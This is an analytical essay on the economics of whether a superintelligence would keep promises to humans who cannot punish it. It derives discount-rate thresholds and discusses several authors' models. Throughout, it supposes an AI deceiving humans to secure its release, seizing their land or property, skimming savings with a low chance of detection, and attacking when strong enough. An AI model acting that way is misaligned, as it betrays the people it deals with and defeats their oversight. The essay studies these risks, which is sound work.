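# How patient a superintelligence must be for keeping promises to powerless humans to pay

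## Why would a superintelligence's patience decide whether it keeps a promise?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. None exists yet, but economists, lawyers and AI safety researchers already disagree about how one would treat people who could not stop or punish it, including whether it would keep its promises to them. Suppose a superintelligence has promised humans that they may keep their land, and later finds a use for that land. No court or army could stop it from taking the land, so it would need its own reason to keep its word. One possible reason comes from the economics of repeated dealings. Breaking the promise brings a single gain, whereas being trusted by others brings a gain every year, so an agent that cares enough about later years will keep the promise out of self-interest.

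The answer matters most to people who would depend on promises. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argues in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that AIs will outcompete humans economically, so humanity's whole stake in the future rests on the survival of present laws, contracts and property rights. A pensioner's shares and a citizen's right to welfare payments, for example, would have to be honoured even after their holders had lost the power to enforce them.

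Humans often keep promises out of honour, without calculating the benefit. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares trace this habit to evolution. They argue that a good reputation helps people who deal with each other repeatedly, but its rewards come late, and a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than a talent for spotting when reputation is at stake. They see little reason to expect AI training to produce the same distaste. An AI that valued keeping its word for its own sake might do so without considering future gain. Patience matters in the harder case, where an AI keeps a promise only when doing so serves its other goals.

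### What an agent that nobody can punish stands to lose

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is either impossible or leaves one worse off, and calls a commitment credible when others believe the actor will follow through. Courts normally enforce contracts by making a party that breaks one worse off. But in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein point out that if an AI agreed not to attack humanity and then attacked, no working court would remain to hear the case, and perhaps nobody to bring it. Something other than a court would therefore have to make the AI worse off for breaking its promise.

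Reputation is the obvious candidate for what a superintelligence would lose by breaking a promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) treats it as a valuable asset that its owner can put up as collateral, much as a borrower pledges a house. A lender must be able to seize the house, but powerless humans have the advantage that they don't need to seize a reputation. It loses its value as soon as others stop relying on its owner, and even a very weak party can stop relying on a very strong one.

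What a superintelligence would lose by breaking a promise depends on who stops cooperating with it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson supposes that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips wants zinc that humans own. If the AI seizes all the zinc, the people it took from have little reason to produce more, so it can take less in later years.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi focuses instead on how bystanders would react. The other forty-nine US states could amend the constitution to take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of private wealth, and could easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in ownership everywhere else. Likewise, if a group of AIs robbed humans, each AI would wonder whether it was next. As evidence that such losses are large, Assadi cites Russia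 between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and tried to eliminate private trade, with ruinous results. Russia was also fighting a civil war after a world war, so it is unclear from this case how much of the ruin came from lost trust. An advantage of Assadi's argument is that it works even if human labour is worthless, as long as there are other AIs whose confidence matters. Assadi concedes that it fails if a single AI outgrows everyone else.

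Expropriation means taking people's resources without consent or payment, in breach of a promise. A superintelligence that does this gains G once and loses L every year afterwards. G is what it gets immediately by breaking the promise, minus what keeping it would have brought at that moment. L is what it forgoes each year because others no longer trust it.

How long L lasts depends on how others respond. Economists usually begin with grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats once and never again afterwards. Game theorists call the refusal to cooperate a "punishment", but it only means that others stop dealing with the superintelligence, not that they fine it, confine it or switch it off. In the version of Thompson's model that includes rival AIs, humans whose zinc the local AI has stolen permanently move part of their production to a rival's territory.

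Grim trigger is an optimistic assumption about whether promises will hold. It requires others to notice the breach, have something worth withholding, and keep withholding it even after they could gain from reconciling. Real victims sometimes forgive, and some have no other customer. A milder response punishes the cheat less, so an AI too impatient to keep its word under grim trigger would not keep it under a more forgiving strategy either.

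### How to compare a gain now with a loss every year

Salib and Goldstein give a simple numerical illustration of the choice. Either side can attack an unsuspecting opponent and collect 5,000 once, or trade and collect 3 each round. After 1,667 rounds, trade has yielded more. The example ignores the fact that an agent may value later rounds less than earlier ones. They remark in a footnote that including this discounting would generally just mean that cooperation needed more rounds to win. This is wrong for an impatient enough agent, because its discounted gains from trade never add up to 5,000, however many rounds it plays.

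The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit received a period from now. It lies between 0 and 1, and a more patient agent has a δ closer to 1. If δ is 0.95 a year, one unit is worth 0.95 now if it is due next year and 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, if it is due in two years. The discount rate expresses the same thing as a yearly percentage. The effective discount rate, k, is the rate at which an agent actually discounts later gains, whatever the cause. For a period of one year, δ = e^(−k), so a rate of 5% gives a δ of 0.951. Some authors apply the rate once a year rather than continuously and write δ = 1/(1 + k), which gives 0.952. At low rates the difference is too small to matter.

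Now suppose the grab is worth twenty years of lost benefits, so that G is 20 and L is 1 a year for ever. An AI that did not discount future benefits would do better by keeping its promise once more than twenty years had passed. An AI that does discount them has to compare the grab with what an endless income of 1 a year is worth today. A fund that earns 5% a year must hold 20 to pay out 1 a year without shrinking, so at a discount rate of 5% the endless income is worth 20, the same as the grab, and the AI has no preference. At 4% the income is worth 25 and the AI keeps its promise, while at 10% it is worth 10 and the AI breaks it. In this example, then, the AI prefers to keep its promise only if its discount rate is below 5% a year.

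| Yearly discount rate (k) | Discount factor (δ) | Value today of 1 unit a year for ever | Years until keeping the promise overtakes a grab worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | no limit | 20 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 100 | 22 |
| 2% | 0.980 | 50 | 26 |
| 4% | 0.961 | 25 | 40 |
| 5% | 0.951 | 20 | never |
| 10% | 0.905 | 10 | never |

The last column, which bears on the footnote, shows that moderate discounting only delays the moment when cooperation pulls ahead, from 20 years to 26 to 40. With heavier discounting, cooperation never pulls ahead, because the far future adds too little to close the gap, even over infinitely many years. If an attack yields 5,000 and each round of trade yields 3, the threshold is a discount factor of 0.9994 a round. If a round lasts a day, an agent can discount at about 22% a year and still prefer to trade. If a round lasts a year, it must discount at no more than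 0.06% a year. Results of this kind therefore depend heavily on how quickly trust brings returns, which also follows from the general rule that the highest tolerable rate is L divided by G.

This assumes that the agent applies the same discount rate to every future year. Economists took that assumption from a model that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way, and *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reports that experiments have since contradicted nearly every part of the model in at least some situations. A superintelligence might not fit the model either, but a constant rate is still the natural place to start because it reduces patience to a single number that we can compare with G and L.

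### Lateness, risk and better uses for resources

That single number can reflect quite different causes. Frederick and colleagues distinguish "time discounting", which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, from "time preference", which is the desire for a benefit sooner rather than later. People tend to mix up the two when they call an AI patient or impatient, so it helps to consider the causes separately.

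An agent with pure time preference values a benefit less just because it comes later, even if the benefit is certain to arrive and the agent has no better use for its resources in the meantime. This preference is part of the agent's goals. For example, an agent that wants to maximize the total number of paperclips ever made, no matter when they are made, has a pure time preference of zero.

The same paperclip-maker may also doubt that the later benefits will come at all. John Rae, the Scottish economist whose 1834 book opened the study of such choices, noticed that people in safe occupations and healthy countries save, while "sailors and soldiers are prodigals", and he attributed the difference to danger. Economists measure this danger by the hazard rate, the yearly chance that an expected stream of benefits ends. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a theoretical paper on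 firms and their records, defines the discount factor, δ, as the player's patience multiplied by the probability that the player is still in the game after each period. A player who cares about next year exactly as much as this one, but has a 5% chance of dropping out, has a δ of 0.95 and behaves much like a player who is certain to survive but prefers things sooner. When impatience and risk are both written as yearly rates, they add up, so 1% of pure time preference and a hazard rate of 4% make an effective discount rate of 5%.

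For a superintelligence, the hazard includes its own destruction and any other event that would end the reward for honesty. For example, the AI might survive but lose the trade its reputation had won to a rival, or humans might run out of things to offer it.

Even a safe agent with no pure time preference can act impatiently if it can invest its resources. Land taken today can hold factories that build more factories. If a superintelligence can double its resources every year, one unit now is worth two units due next year, whatever its pure time preference. Its rate of return, r, is the yearly growth it can get by investing what it already holds. Unlike a hazard, the return does not simply add to pure time preference. An AI that can invest at 8% needs only about 0.92 units now to have one unit next year, so it will not give up more than 0.92 for a promise of that unit, whether its pure time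 preference is zero or 3%. Any chance that the promised unit fails to arrive lowers the figure further.

Knowing an AI's goals is not enough to tell how patient it will be, because only one of these causes lies in its goals. In 1930 the American economist Irving Fisher distinguished "personal" factors, such as foresight and self-control, from "objective" ones, such as risk and expected wealth. Under this distinction, two copies of the same AI could have identical goals but very different effective discount rates if one of them faced strong rivals or had a highly productive new technology to invest in.

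Thompson holds the more hopeful of the two main expectations in this debate. He expects a digital mind to be patient enough not to take everything, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. However, the restraint he predicts from an unrivalled AI looks more like taxation than a kept promise. Backups also mainly affect the risk of the AI's own death. They have little bearing on the risk from rivals or on how fast the AI's other investments might grow.

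Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to break its promises to humans however patient it is, because humans could not punish it and it would have no reason to give up resources "when it can simply lie". They do not discuss discount rates, but in the terms used here they dispute the size of L, the loss that Thompson's AI suffers in every year after a theft. On their view, a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by cheating humans, so patience would give it no reason to keep its word.

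## How patient must it be?

Thompson concludes that an AI with no rivals, ruling humans who cannot escape, would still avoid ruining them as long as it was "sufficiently patient". The patience required depends on three payoffs. A superintelligence receives c in every period it keeps its promise. If it breaks the promise, it receives b in that period and p in every period afterwards, when nobody trusts it any more. It is tempted to break the promise only if b is greater than c, and has something to lose by breaking it only if c is greater than p.

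### Deriving the threshold

Keeping the promise for ever is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on. Magazinnik, in *Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, adds up this endless series with a short trick. Call the total y. Everything after the first payment is the same series again, starting one period later, so y = c + δy, and therefore y = c/(1 − δ). Breaking the promise brings b at once, followed by an endless series of p that starts a period later, so it is worth b + δp/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise pays if

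c/(1 − δ) ≥ b + δp/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives c ≥ b(1 − δ) + δp, and solving for δ gives the patience threshold:

δ ≥ (b − c)/(b − p).

Magazinnik's example is a trade agreement between the United States and the European Union. Each side gains 10 a period under free trade, 12 in a period when it alone protects its industries, and 4 a period once both do. The threshold is (12 − 10)/(12 − 4), or 1/4, so a government could care about the next period only a quarter as much as the present one and still keep its markets open.

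The condition is easier to read in terms of the one-time gain, G, and the later loss, L. G is b − c, L is c − p, and the two add up to b − p. So keeping the promise pays if

δ ≥ G/(G + L).

In the trade example G is 2 and L is 6, which gives 1/4 again. If the losses flow continuously instead of arriving once a period, an endless loss of L a year is worth L/k today at a discount rate of k. The promise is worth keeping if L/k is at least G, or

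k ≤ L/G.

The two conditions agree. Putting δ = 1/(1 + k) into the one for δ turns it into the one for k.

Humans who can only refuse to deal with a superintelligence cannot push its payoff p below what it would earn without them. Unless other AIs also withdraw, L can therefore be no larger than the value of human cooperation. Firms that keep prices high without any explicit agreement can do more to a cheat than go back to ordinary competition, according to *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission. They can start a price war that pushes the cheat's profits below the normal level for a while. In one European case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to take business from a chosen rival.

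### Only the ratio counts

Multiplying G and L by a million changes neither condition. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same in their example, where two firms share a monopoly profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the other gains the other's half of the profit once, then loses its own half in every later period. The threshold is 1/2 whatever the size of the market. With n firms it is 1 − 1/n, because each firm has a smaller share to lose and more to take from the others.

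The table applies the rule to grabs of different sizes, measured in years of lost benefits. It uses the same L for every year, so it leaves out any growth in the stakes.

| One-time gain (G), in years of lost benefits | Highest yearly discount rate (k) | Lowest yearly discount factor (δ) | Time for a later benefit to lose half its value at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 1 year |
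| 10 | 10% | 0.909 | 7 years |
| 100 | 1% | 0.990 | 70 years |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.9999 | 6,900 years |

An agent facing a grab worth one year of benefits needs to be as patient as a firm in the two-firm cartel. If the grab is worth 10,000 years of benefits, the agent needs to be as patient as a firm in a cartel of 10,001. To keep its word in that case, it would have to give a benefit due in 6,900 years at least half the weight of a benefit today.

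The rule also gives the smallest yearly loss that would deter an agent, which is the agent's discount rate multiplied by G. In Assadi's Alaskan example, if the other states discounted at 5% a year, seizing $1 trillion would be unprofitable only if it cost them at least $50 billion a year in lost trust. At 1% a year, the threshold would be $10 billion.

The size of the stakes cancels out, but the required patience still depends on how many promises the superintelligence could break. Under grim trigger, others stop dealing with it after any breach, so L is the same whether it takes one farm or all of them. The relevant G is therefore the value of everything it could take at once. The whole world's trust may be worth far more than one person's land but less than everyone's land together.

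### A discount factor means little without the length of a period

A required δ of 0.9999 may not be demanding if a period lasts a day. If a grab is worth twenty years of benefits and the AI would lose those benefits in yearly instalments, the required δ is 20/21, or 0.952. With monthly instalments a twelfth the size, it is 0.996, and with daily ones it is 0.99986. All three describe an agent that discounts at about 5% a year. The required δ is closer to 1 for shorter periods only because an agent discounts tomorrow less than next year.

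More frequent dealings make promises easier to keep when they shrink the gain from cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues list frequent interaction among the conditions that help firms collude. A firm that undercuts its rivals collects extra sales only until they respond, so if they can respond within a week instead of a year, G falls to about a week's worth of extra profit. Similarly, a superintelligence that pays humans weekly gains only about a week's work by cheating, because they will stop working after one missed payment. But if it takes their land, it gets all the land at once, however often they had been trading. Paying weekly therefore helps much more to secure a promise of wages than a promise of ownership.

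### Salib and Goldstein's trade game

Salib and Goldstein's trade game combines both sorts of promise, because in every round each side can either carry out a small contract or attack and end the game. Here b is 5,000, c is 3 and p is 0, so the threshold is 4,997/5,000, the 0.9994 a round given earlier. The discounted value of trade can never exceed 3/(1 − δ). At a δ of 0.9999 that limit is 30,000, and trade overtakes the attack after about 1,824 rounds instead of the 1,667 needed without discounting, which fits their footnote on discounting. At 0.9995 the limit is only 6,000, and trade takes about 3,583 rounds to overtake the attack. At 0.999 all future trade is worth at most 3,000, so it never does.

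The article does not specify how long a round lasts. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan 2025), Salib describes humans and AIs waking up "every day" and deciding whether to fight or trade. With daily rounds, trade brings in 1,095 a year, and the attack is worth about four and a half years of trade. The continuous rate of 22% given earlier for this case means that the AI could discount a benefit by up to 20% for each year of delay. With weekly rounds, the limit falls to about 3% a year.

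Salib and Goldstein remark that only the relationship between their payoffs matters, not the exact values. They are discussing a single round of conflict, in which each side only has to rank the outcomes. In a repeated game, the patience required also depends on the relative sizes of the payoffs. Any attack payoff above 3 ranks attack above trade in a single round, but a payoff of 50 would require a δ of 0.94 and one of 50,000 a δ of 0.99994.

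The model's rule for attacks also makes an AI look safe once 1,667 rounds have passed. An attack at any point sets the attacker's total at 5,000 and wipes out whatever it had earned from trade. After 1,667 rounds an AI has earned 5,001, so it would lose by attacking even if trade were about to end. This rule might be reasonable if a war destroyed most of what the AI had built up. But a superintelligence that could take human property without a fight would presumably keep its earlier earnings and add the 5,000 to them. In every round, it would then compare the attack only with the trade still to come. Without discounting, trade would be the better choice only while at least 1,667 rounds remained.

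The appendix to the article has the same feature. Salib and Goldstein use smaller numbers there: a successful attack yields 10, each round of trade yields 4, and the game runs for three rounds. Trade brings 12, more than an immediate attack, but an AI that traded for two rounds and then attacked would end with 18. If the discount factor δ is at least about 0.82, three rounds of trade are worth more than an immediate attack. Between 0.6 and 0.82 trade needs more rounds, as expected from the footnote, and below 0.6 no number of rounds is enough.

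Keeping small promises takes much less patience than keeping the promise not to attack. Salib and Goldstein also give payoffs for a single sale without courts to enforce it. An honest exchange gives each side 3, taking the goods without paying gives 5, and no trade gives 1. If one theft ended all later sales, the threshold for δ would be (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5 a round, compared with 0.9994 for the promise not to attack. Suppose an AI has a δ of 0.999 a day, so it discounts a benefit by about 31% for each year of delay. It would pay for every delivery while it was too weak to attack, and attack as soon as it could. A long record of honoured contracts would show that its δ was at least 0.5, but would be almost no evidence of whether it would keep the promise not to attack.

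### What changes when humans cannot fight back

Salib and Goldstein designed their model for AIs of "roughly human level", which have something to fear from a war. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, so an AI that already holds half of everything would lose by starting a war. Because its G is negative, it will keep the peace even if it cares nothing about the future. An AI that was certain to win without destroying anything would gain the other half, so whether it kept the peace would depend on its patience.

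Removing the destruction caused by fighting from the trade game itself makes less difference. In the version without contracts, peace gives each side 3,000, whereas an attack gives the attacker 5,000 and the victim nothing, so fighting destroys 1,000. If fighting destroyed nothing, the attacker would collect 6,000 and the threshold would rise from 0.9994 to 0.9995. With daily rounds, the AI could then discount the future by at most 17% a year instead of 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the value of trade matters more than the destruction caused by fighting. If each round of trade were worth 0.3 to the AI instead of 3, the limit would be about 2% a year.

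Salib and Goldstein accept that neither incentive would hold for an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could attack with trivial losses and would gain little from trade. Salib likewise told Filan that the AIs in question must be neither too weak nor too strong. But he and Goldstein expect that human labour could stay worth buying long after AIs had surpassed people at every task. If so, a superintelligence could be certain of victory and still have an L above zero, and the formula would apply to it without the risk of defeat.

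### When less trust is lost, or lost later

All these thresholds assume grim trigger. Weaker responses lower the highest discount rate at which the promise holds, as the table below shows for a grab worth twenty years of benefits.

| What follows the breach | Highest yearly discount rate (k) |
|---|---|
| Everyone notices at once and all trust ends for good | 5% |
| Each year there is a 10% chance that others find out, and then all trust ends | 3.7% |
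| Others find out after ten years, and then all trust ends | 3.5% |
| All trust ends at once but returns after thirty years | 2.9% |
| There is a 50% chance that others notice at once; otherwise they never do | 2.5% |
| Everyone notices, but the AI loses only a quarter of the benefits of trust | 1.25% |
| There is a 50% chance that others notice, and the AI then loses only a quarter of the benefits | 0.6% |

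If others detect the breach with probability q, the superintelligence expects to lose only qL a year. The conditions become

δ ≥ G/(G + qL) and k ≤ qL/G.

A 50% chance of detection therefore halves the highest discount rate at which the promise holds, and a 10% chance cuts it to a tenth. If detection causes only a partial loss of trust, the rate falls in the same way, and the two effects multiply. With a 50% chance of detection and a loss of only a quarter of the benefits, a grab worth 20 years of benefits is as tempting as one worth 160 years that is certain to be detected and ends all the benefits.

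A delay in discovering a breach weakens the incentive to keep promises less than doubt about whether it will be discovered at all. If a breach stays secret for ten years, the superintelligence still loses the benefits of every later year, and an agent with a discount rate of a few per cent cares about most of them. Trust that declines gradually has the same effect as a discovery at an uncertain date. If a tenth of the remaining trust disappears each year, the limit on the discount rate is again about 3.7%.

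How likely others are to notice depends on the kind of breach. Nobody could overlook the seizure of a country's farmland, but a superintelligence that managed people's savings might quietly keep part of the returns. Suppose it skims an amount g every year and has a yearly chance q of being caught, after which it loses both the skimming and the yearly benefits of trust, L. Honesty is then the better choice if the superintelligence's discount rate, k, is at most qL/g. With a 1% chance of discovery each year, a theft as large as the yearly benefits of trust would be worthwhile for any agent with a discount rate above 1%. If the theft were a tenth as large, it would be worthwhile only for an agent with a rate above 10%. Small thefts are easier to hide but also give the agent less reason to risk its reputation.

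A superintelligence that broke a promise in a large economy might not lose everyone's trust. Salib told Filan that reputation can support trade without courts, but mostly in small, close-knit communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. He thinks strangers need institutions to back up their promises. In a world economy with billions of parties, many would know little about a breach that did not affect them, and some would have reasons to keep trading. But a superintelligence's most important partners might be few and well informed, and then that small group could take away most of the benefits of trade.

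Trust may also recover. Magazinnik shows that if the other side refuses to cooperate for a fixed number of periods and then starts again, the required δ is always higher than under grim trigger. In the free-trade example, one period of retaliation instead of an endless trade war raises the threshold only from 0.25 to 0.33, because the loss from one period without trade is already three times the gain from cheating. The length of the refusal matters far more for a grab worth twenty years of benefits. If the refusal lasts fifty years, keeping the promise is worthwhile at discount rates up to 4.5%, close to the 5% limit for a permanent refusal, but if it lasts twenty-five years, the limit falls to 1.9%. If others forgave the superintelligence in less than twenty years, it would lose less than it had gained even without discounting, so no amount of patience would make keeping the promise worthwhile.

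## When would no amount of patience be enough?

No amount of patience is enough if a superintelligence would earn at least as much in later years by breaking its promise as by keeping it. Trust that returns too quickly is one way this can happen. The patience threshold, G/(G + L), reaches 1 when the yearly loss, L, is zero, and rises above 1 when L turns negative. Any agent that discounts the future at all has a discount factor below 1, so it can't meet such a threshold. Caring more about later years then gives the superintelligence no reason to keep its word, and may give it another reason to break it.

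### A patient AI that takes without paying

Thompson describes an AI that never trades honestly, even if it is very patient. No government can punish it, but equally strong AIs rule the territories around it. In each period it can buy the humans' zinc at the market price, steal all of it, or "skim" an amount small enough that people put up with it. Humans see what it has done and decide whether to stay. After a total theft, they permanently move part of their production to a rival.

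In each period the AI gets S if it steals everything, T if it skims, s if it takes what remains after people have moved, and E if it buys honestly. Thompson assumes that S > T > s > E. With skimming in the place of a kept promise, the general threshold becomes

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Thompson then removes the rivals, so humans can no longer flee. They have no choices at all in this version, but the AI's takings still fall to s after a total theft because people produce less. The condition on δ is therefore the same, and Thompson now calls the moderate option a tax. He takes the idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a population has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity.

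Suppose that S is 100, T is 40, s is 10 and E is 5. The table gives the value today of each policy.

| Policy | First period | Each later period | Value at δ = 0.5 | Value at δ = 0.9 | Value at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal everything | 100 | 10 | 110 | 190 | 1,090 |
| Tax | 40 | 40 | 80 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Buy honestly | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |

Taxing overtakes theft at a δ of 60/90, or 0.67. Honest trade would need a δ of at least 95/90, or 1.06, which is impossible because δ can't exceed 1. After robbing everyone, the AI still collects 10 a period without giving anything in return, compared with 5 from buying, so L is −5. More patience therefore increases theft's advantage over honest trade, from 100 at a δ of 0.5 to 590 at 0.99.

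If production collapsed after a total theft, s might not be larger than E. If s were 2, a δ of 0.97 would be enough for the AI to prefer honest trade to theft. But it would still prefer taxing, which brings 40 a period, to trading, which brings 5. In the version with rivals, people tolerate skimming because they would lose more by leaving. A promise to pay the market price would hold only if people reacted to a small theft as harshly as to a total one, and the humans in Thompson's model would hurt themselves by doing so.

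So patience protects humans from ruin in these models, but it doesn't secure them a fair price. Thompson extends this reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient AI that owned humans would give them food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract from them over time. He also thinks that an AI might commit to limits, for example by fixing a tax schedule or capping its share, so that people dared to produce more. Suppose that a credible cap raised output by a quarter, so that S became 125 and T became 50. The AI would gain 10 more a period, and would need a δ of 0.65 to respect the cap. A patient superintelligence might well keep such a promise, but the promise would only limit how much it takes.

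Even the tax depends on humans being the best users of their own resources. After the theft, Thompson's AI lives off whatever people produce. If it could run the mines with its own machines and earn 45 a period, the threshold for taxing would be 60/55, or 1.09, so no AI would be patient enough to leave the mines in human hands. Thompson replies that an AI may have better things to do than dig for zinc, such as interstellar engineering. But that gives the AI a reason to leave the digging to humans only while it has too few machines to do both.

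Thompson also warns against a proposal to make AI safer by building AIs that care only about the near future. Some researchers favor this because such an AI would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. He argues that it could backfire, and in the example an AI with a δ below 0.67 would take everything from humans. But his warning applies to an AI that already has unstoppable power, and a short-sighted AI might never have sought it.

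### Payment in advance

In Thompson's bleakest model, the AI has only one chance to deal with humans, so it has no future relationship to protect. He adapts the model from economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Humans move first and decide whether to produce a large surplus or only enough to live on. The AI steals any surplus. If humans produce only enough to live on, there is almost nothing to steal, but the AI can pay them in advance for zinc they will make later.

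The payoffs now rank S > E > I > s, where I is what the AI gets by ignoring humans and doing something else. Because the zinc arrives late, the AI values the trade at βE, where β is its discount factor for the wait. It pays in advance if βE is at least I, or

β ≥ I/E.

If E is 50 and I is 30, β must be at least 0.6. A less patient AI ignores the humans, who go on living at subsistence. Humans who accept the payment deliver the zinc, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have.

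The model requires so little patience because it is the humans who make a promise. It therefore does not protect anything that already exists, such as land, savings or a pension fund. Humans would also have to use up the payment before the AI could take it back, and the AI must be unable to force them to work. Patience can fail completely here too, because if the AI could do as well without human zinc, I would equal E and the required β would be 1.

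Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, provided the bargain were easy to define and enforce. This reply is weak if the AI is a superintelligence that humans can't punish, because it could take the payment and keep polluting, or seize whatever humans had meant to offer.

### When a betrayal changes nobody's behaviour

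All of these models assume that humans respond to theft by producing less or leaving. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that humans could make an AI's later reward depend on its honesty. They imagine an AI that humans can still switch off. It promises that if humans let it grow into a superintelligence, it will devote a large share of the universe's resources to a future they would love. Both sides may badly want the deal, because a reckless rival might be two months away from building another superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the first AI.

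An AI that will keep the deal and one that will not both say yes, so humans would release both or neither. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a shorter page on the same website, concludes that the AI has no incentive to follow through because "humanity treats betrayers and dealkeepers alike". Once released and fully grown, the superintelligence already has what humans gave it and cannot lose it by breaking its word, so L is zero and no amount of patience is enough.

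Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to someone buying a used car who cannot tell whether it works. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the seller asks for $8,000, so the buyer should pay only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. But sellers who recognise such a buyer will bring out the broken cars, which lowers that chance. The same sellers might be honest with a mechanic. Yudkowsky and Soares think a realistic AI would be like these sellers, and would keep its deals only with parties able to check.

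They don't think betrayal is inevitable between agents that can check how the other will act. They and colleagues at their research institute wrote programs that could read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One, called FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and the researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate. This works in a single encounter with no later reward, so the programs need no patience. But each side must understand how the other makes decisions, and humans cannot yet do that with an AI, let alone with a superintelligence.

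The best reply is that people can observe a superintelligence's later conduct even if they cannot observe its present intentions. Farmers, for example, would notice if it took their land. In Thompson's repeated game, humans see the AI's choice in each period before they respond. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, gives two conditions under which reputation can do this. Players must be able to see enough of each other's past behaviour, and they must be likely to play again, possibly with other partners. In its reputation games, players change partners at random every round, so the player who refuses to cooperate with a cheat is often one it never cheated.

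This reply doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the original deal. Humans deciding whether to release an AI cannot yet see how it will behave as a superintelligence, and its record from when it was weaker may not help. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, but remark that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. The reply does show that L need not be zero after the release, because if people still have labour or cooperation worth having, they can withhold it from a superintelligence they have seen cheat.

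Other AIs might not react even to a betrayal that everybody saw. Assadi expects them to wonder whether they will be betrayed next. But if they can inspect a superintelligence's internal workings, they may already know that it cheats only those who cannot inspect it. They would then learn nothing new when it robbed humans, and they would go on trading with it. Assadi's argument is therefore strongest if AIs find each other about as hard to read as humans find them. Techniques that would let AIs make reliable deals with one another could also remove their reason to care how one of them treats humans.

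Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the European powers that drove Native Americans from land promised by treaty. Those powers expected no serious retaliation and had little trust left to lose, since they already had a poor reputation for keeping their word. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some European factions mostly kept their treaties. The broken treaties show that powerful parties do sometimes betray weak ones openly, but not whether L was too small or the governments were too impatient. Settlers who wanted land at once might have broken a treaty that a more patient government would have found worth keeping.

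### Gains that arrive as slowly as the losses

Patience matters in the general threshold because the gain from breaking a promise comes now and the losses come later. But stolen land and factories produce gains every year. Suppose that a stolen farm yields 6 units a year forever and that the superintelligence loses 5 units a year forever because others trust it less. At a discount rate of 1%, the farm is worth 600 units and the trust 500. At 10%, they are worth 60 and 50. The discount rate divides both values, so it doesn't affect which is larger, and the superintelligence takes the farm however patient it is.

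This changes the calculation for Assadi's Alaskan example. Suppose the $1 trillion of private wealth earns 5% a year. If the other states seized and kept it, they would gain $50 billion a year, so the seizure would be unprofitable only if it cost them more than $50 billion a year in lost trust. The earlier figure of $10 billion a year, for states that discount at 1%, treated the wealth as a sum received at once, but to such states an income of $50 billion a year for ever is worth $5 trillion.

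Impatience can still do harm in this situation. If trust brings a superintelligence 6 units a year and the farm would bring it 5, it has no reason to take the farm and keep it. But if it discounts at 10% and could sell the farm for 100 units, it would rather take the farm and sell it, because the trust is worth only 60 units to it. Enough patience removes this temptation, but no amount helps when the farm yields more each year than the trust.

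Timing matters a great deal when only the costs or only the benefits of cooperation come later, and this seems to hold for people too. Kölle and Lauer (2018), in *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, tested this with a social dilemma, in which each person gains by leaving the cooperating to others. Participants cooperated substantially less when only the benefits were delayed, and substantially more when only the costs were.

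Many of the promises that matter most to humans involve steady payments, such as a pension or the share of the universe in Yudkowsky and Soares's imagined deal. Suppose a superintelligence has promised humans a tenth of its income, and that it would earn 100 a year without anyone's trust. If trust raises its income to 120, it hands over 12 and keeps 108. If it stopped paying, it would get 120 for one year and 100 in every later year, so it needs a δ of at least 0.6 (12/20) to keep paying. If trust raises its income only to 110, it hands over 11 and keeps 99, which is less than it would earn without trust. The required δ is then 1.1, which no amount of patience can reach. Trust must raise its income by more than about 11% for any amount of patience to be enough, and above that point quite modest patience often is.

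Sometimes patience actually favours an attack. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, model two rivals who contest the same prize in every period, and who both pay for arms to hold their position. A fight destroys part of one period's prize, but the winner then keeps the whole prize for ever and needs no more arms. The loser is gone and cannot punish anyone. Fighting pays if the discount factor is above

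D/(A + D),

where D is what a fight destroys and A is what the two sides together spend on arms each period. A patient player puts more weight on the years of saved arms spending, so it is more willing to fight.

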